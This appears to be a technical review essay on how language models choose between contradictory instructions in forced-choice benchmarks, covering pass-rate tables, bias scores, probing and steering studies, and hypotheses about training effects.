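A model can explain photosynthesis without using commas, so a prompt that asks for both doesn't test which requirement the model would give up. In forced-choice tests, researchers write prompts in which at least one requirement has to fail, and record which ones the responses still meet. Most of these tests set one constraint against another and don't rate how well the response answers the request. They can show which kinds of constraint a model favors, but they give only indirect evidence about how it weighs constraints against content.

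### Impossible prompts

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva gave 15 models 444 prompts that no response should be able to satisfy. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 3.1 405B. Programs checked individual constraints 55,645 times, or about eight times per response. Most of the prompts combine many constraints that cannot all be met. About 55 are built around a direct contradiction, such as a ban on the letter "e" and an instruction to include the word "telephone".

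Each kind of contradiction had three prompts, so each "in conflict" figure below comes from about 45 responses. The figures for constraints given alone come from ordinary prompts in the same benchmark.

| Constraint kept more often | Alone | In conflict | Constraint kept less often | Alone | In conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 98% | 73% | Avoid a letter that they contain | 47% | 0% |
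| Use no digits | 99% | 91% | Include integers with a given sum | 49% | 0% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | 87% | 56% | Make sentences steadily longer or shorter | 52% | 7% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the previous one | 86% | 62% | Never repeat a word | 47% | 2% |
| Put animals in order using clues | 65% | 33% | Avoid a letter that all their names contain | 47% | 7% |

Vasileva derives three rules from these and similar results. Models keep concrete inclusion over abstract avoidance, prohibitions over requirements, and natural structure over imposed structure. (The paper illustrates the third rule with 56% against 0%, where the losing constraint makes sentence lengths grow very quickly. Models met that one 64% of the time when it was alone.)

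Vasileva calls the rules deterministic, but the favored constraint also failed in 9% to 67% of the responses in the table. Models drop a ban under one of the first two rules and a requirement under the other, so they don't consistently favor either type of constraint.

### Preference or ability

A simpler rule fits every row of the table: models kept the constraint that they meet more often when it appears alone. The 47% for the letter ban is probably too high for a prompt that bans "e", because "e" is the most common letter and the ordinary prompts ban letters that rank 5th to 15th in frequency.

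Vasileva explains the last two rows differently, suggesting that models protect whichever constraint took more planning. In these rows, models keep the ordering puzzle and the sentence links over other constraints. This looks like a reversal, because on prompts with many constraints models lose those two faster than the constraints they give up here. But both are easier for models when given alone, so the planning explanation isn't needed.

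Models' ability to meet each constraint also explains most of the pattern on the larger impossible prompts. Across 32 of the 36 constraint types, the rank correlation between pass rates on impossible and ordinary prompts is about 0.96. For example, models avoided a forbidden word on 93% of impossible prompts but hit an exact character count on only 1%, and they find the character count much harder on ordinary prompts too.

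Models' ability to meet each constraint can't fully explain which one they give up. The letter ban held in none of the 45 responses that also had to include certain words. If models had picked one of the two constraints at random and then met it as often as they do when it is the only one, the ban would have held in about 10.

This still doesn't show that models ignored the ban. A writer trying to follow both instructions as far as possible might use "telephone" once and avoid "e" everywhere else. The program would record that as a complete success for the required word and a complete failure of the ban, which a model could pass only by leaving the word out.

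The result for digits has a similar problem. The instruction is to use no digits and to write numbers as words. A model that must also include integers adding up to 20 can write "twelve" and "eight", which most readers would accept as obeying both instructions, but the program counts only numbers written as digits. An audit of the benchmark found the same kind of error on ordinary prompts, where models numbered a list in words and the program didn't recognize the numbering. However, the sum requirement also failed every time when its wording explicitly specified numbers "as digits", so ambiguous wording doesn't fully explain the result.

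A response with only two sentences, a short one followed by a longer one, meets both the requirement that sentence lengths alternate and the requirement that they grow. Vasileva mentions six responses that did this, but reports elsewhere in the paper that no response to an impossible prompt passed every check. Very short responses also avoided the conflict involving the ban on repeated words.

### Failures that aren't tradeoffs

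When a model misses a constraint on a prompt where every constraint can hold, it hasn't necessarily given that constraint up for another. Vasileva tested for such tradeoffs by measuring whether pairs of constraints tended to fail together, using the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes. The coefficient is negative if one constraint tends to fail when the other passes, as it would in a tradeoff, and zero if the failures are unrelated.

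The average across 601 pairs was +0.07, and only one pair fell below −0.05. A negative value means that both constraints pass less often than expected by chance, although the paper interprets it as a sign that they are easier to meet together. The few large positive values come from constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, if the first letters of a response's sentences have to spell a word, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both that constraint and the one on sentence count.

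On prompts with six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of individual constraints. If failures were independent, it would meet all six on about 40% of prompts ($0.858^6$). At least one constraint would fail on the other 60% or so, even if the model never favored one constraint over another. GPT-5.5 met all six on at least half of the prompts, somewhat more than this estimate.

The gap between the observed rate and the rate expected under independence is larger with more constraints. With eight, the average model met 41% of individual constraints and met all eight on 5.7% of prompts. Multiplying each model's own pass rate across the eight constraints, as if they were independent, and then averaging over models gives only about 1.5%. Small positive correlations add up across the 28 pairs in a prompt, so "nearly independent" describes pairs of constraints better than whole prompts.

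*SWE-IF* (2025) describes a similar multiplicative decline in coding tasks. When given three or more instructions, most advanced models met all of them less than half the time. Independent failures on three instructions would produce that result if models met each one slightly less than 80% of the time. Models followed more instructions when they received them over several turns than all at once, but their code was no more likely to work. The paper suggests that a model working in a single pass tends to prioritize correct code over following every instruction, which would be a real tradeoff between content and constraints.

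Adding constraints can also make each one harder to meet, even when they are met or missed independently. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints given alone. If that rate had held, it would have met all six on about 91% of prompts, so most of the loss comes from the fall in the individual rate to 85.8%. The constraints may all depend on the same limited capacity, such as the model's ability to keep track of its own text, even if no particular pair conflicts.

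The same caution applies to the contrast between Tülu 3 and Qwen2.5, and to a good answer that breaks a constraint, because the model may only have miscounted.

### Direct opposites

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on six pairs of opposite constraints, such as at least 300 words and fewer than 50. The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose constraints that models usually follow. Average compliance with a single constraint was 75% to 91%, depending on the model and how elaborate the prompts were.

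To measure preferences between constraints, they put both in the same message, in both orders, and computed

$$\text{bias} = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{R_1 + R_2}$$

where $R_1$ is the share of responses that meet only the first constraint and $R_2$ the share that meet only the second. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 0.5 means that the model met the first constraint three times as often as the second. Many scores were larger than 0.5 in one direction or the other.

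All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, ten or more sentences to fewer than five, and leaving out two keywords to including them. Their word-count preferences differed, with Qwen2.5 strongly favoring fewer than 50 words and Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoring at least 300.

Qwen2.5 chose the lower word count but the higher sentence count, so its results don't fit a general preference for short or long answers. This may be partly because the score leaves out responses that meet neither constraint. If Qwen2.5 often aimed for 300 words and stopped at 200, the score would omit those attempts and make the model look more inclined to write short answers than it is. The team reports compliance with single constraints only as an average for each model, so differences in how well a model can meet each constraint could still explain some of the biases.

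The preference for leaving out keywords also seems to contradict the first of Vasileva's rules, in which models kept required words. This may be because some opposing constraints are harder to obey than others. Leaving out a keyword like "awesome" is easy because many ordinary answers wouldn't contain it anyway, while avoiding a common letter changes almost every sentence. A useful control would be to check how often responses meet each constraint when the prompt mentions neither.

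Later studies use newer models but don't compute these scores for the same six pairs, so it is unclear whether the biases have changed. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested older and newer models on conflicts over content, keywords and phrases. The models were more likely to follow whichever constraint came later in the prompt. If a test always puts one type of constraint last, the effect of order could therefore look like a preference for that type. Geng and colleagues avoided this by averaging over both orders, and Vasileva by shuffling the constraints.

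Models can also point out the contradiction, but they usually don't. On prompts with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning the problem 97.5% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 45% of its responses. Both are good at detecting conflicts when asked, so failure to notice is unlikely to be the main reason they don't mention them. When He and colleagues told GPT-4o to check for conflicts first, it asked for clarification on 96% of prompts with one conflict, but also on 40% of prompts with none.

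### What hidden states and steering add

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 41 pairs of opposing constraints, such as JSON versus plain English, past versus present tense, and formal versus casual tone. They tested eight models, including three Gemma 4 models, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B. Each constraint appeared in both positions in the prompt.

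When the prompt contained only one of the two constraints, every model complied at least 94% of the time on average. This is partly by design, because many of the pairs involve a matter of degree, such as formality, and the team chose each model's cutoff largely by how well it separated responses to the two constraints given alone. Since each model could usually follow either constraint, these pairs are better suited to measuring preferences than Vasileva's.

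For Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier predicted which instruction the model would follow with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its only inputs were which pair of instructions the prompt contained, how each was phrased, and the position of each constraint. A linear probe on the model's hidden states reached 97% accuracy. Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the outcome beyond these features of the prompt.

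But the simple classifier added separate weights for the pair and the positions, so it could not represent a preference that depends on their combination, such as "JSON over plain English, wherever each appears". The hidden states might encode that combination and nothing more, so some of the 17-point gap may come from ordinary preferences between constraints. A classifier that included the combinations would be a fairer comparison.

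The probes also carried over poorly from one category of constraint to another. Their average accuracy on other categories was 50% for Qwen2.5 7B and 56% for gpt-oss-20b. The probes therefore detect something mostly specific to the kind of constraint, which doesn't look like a general signal for resolving conflicts.

The team then altered Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states as it generated text, pushing it toward the instruction it usually ignored. On four of the pairs, the model then followed that instruction 53% of the time, up from 13%. The effect depended on the constraint. The push produced plain English instead of JSON in 85% of responses and present tense instead of past in 95%, but it almost never worked in the opposite directions.

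The checks may explain this asymmetry better than any preference does. The program for the first pair checks for valid JSON, so text that isn't valid JSON can easily pass as plain English. The program for tense counts text without past-tense verbs as present tense. One steered response to a question about saving money passed as present tense even though it began, "You will not be able to find any practical ways", which is in the future tense and doesn't answer the question. A response can meet such constraints by default, and the same may be true of the bans on digits and keywords.

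### Possible links to training

None of these studies varies the reward, so any link between their results and preference or verifier training is inferred, though the reward formulas suggest what to look for.

Suppose a verifier-trained model receives two contradictory constraints and earns half a point for meeting either one. If both are equally easy, the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged from before reinforcement learning, so the model would keep its existing preference. If one is easier, training should favor it. At the pass rates above, a model that always includes the required word earns about 0.49 points on average, while one that omits the word and tries to avoid the letter earns about 0.24. This would produce the pattern in the impossible pairs, where models kept the easier constraint. Similarly, in the training runs with separate rewards for short and correct answers,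 models learned the easier reward first.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Developers try to keep contradictory constraints out of their training prompts, so models may get little direct practice in choosing between them. A model would also show the same pattern without verifier training if it attempted both constraints and met only the easier one.

Preference training could explain why all six models in *Control Illusion* chose ten or more sentences, since reward models often give longer answers higher scores. It doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 preferred fewer than 50 words. Geng and colleagues suggest that biases common to all the models, such as the one for lowercase, come from pretraining data or model architecture, and that biases that differ between models depend more on how each was built and trained. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

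Training may also affect how often a model refuses. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts that they failed, while the Llama models refused fewer than 1%. Vasileva considers this consistent with RLHF but, again, does not compare a model before and after it. Refusals can distort the forced-choice results, because a reply explaining that "telephone" contains an "e" would pass the check for the required word "telephone". Training with a verifier that gave no credit for pointing out a contradiction would also lead a model to meet one requirement without mentioning the conflict.

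The only training experiment in these papers used supervised fine-tuning. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 examples in which constraints conflicted and the response followed the one with priority, mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples. They trained on four of their six constraint pairs at a time and tested on the other two. The model improved on some of the new pairs, but inconsistently. So imitation alone can change which constraint a model follows, even for some pairs it wasn't trained on.

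Researchers could test the reward's effect directly by giving the same pairs of contradictory constraints to models that started from one checkpoint and differ only in their reinforcement learning reward, such as the verifier-only and CALIF versions of Tülu 3 8B. If verifier training teaches models to favor the easier constraint, the verifier-only version should do so more often than the model it started from. Including pairs whose constraints are equally easy for the starting model would show whether training also creates preferences that aren't explained by ability.
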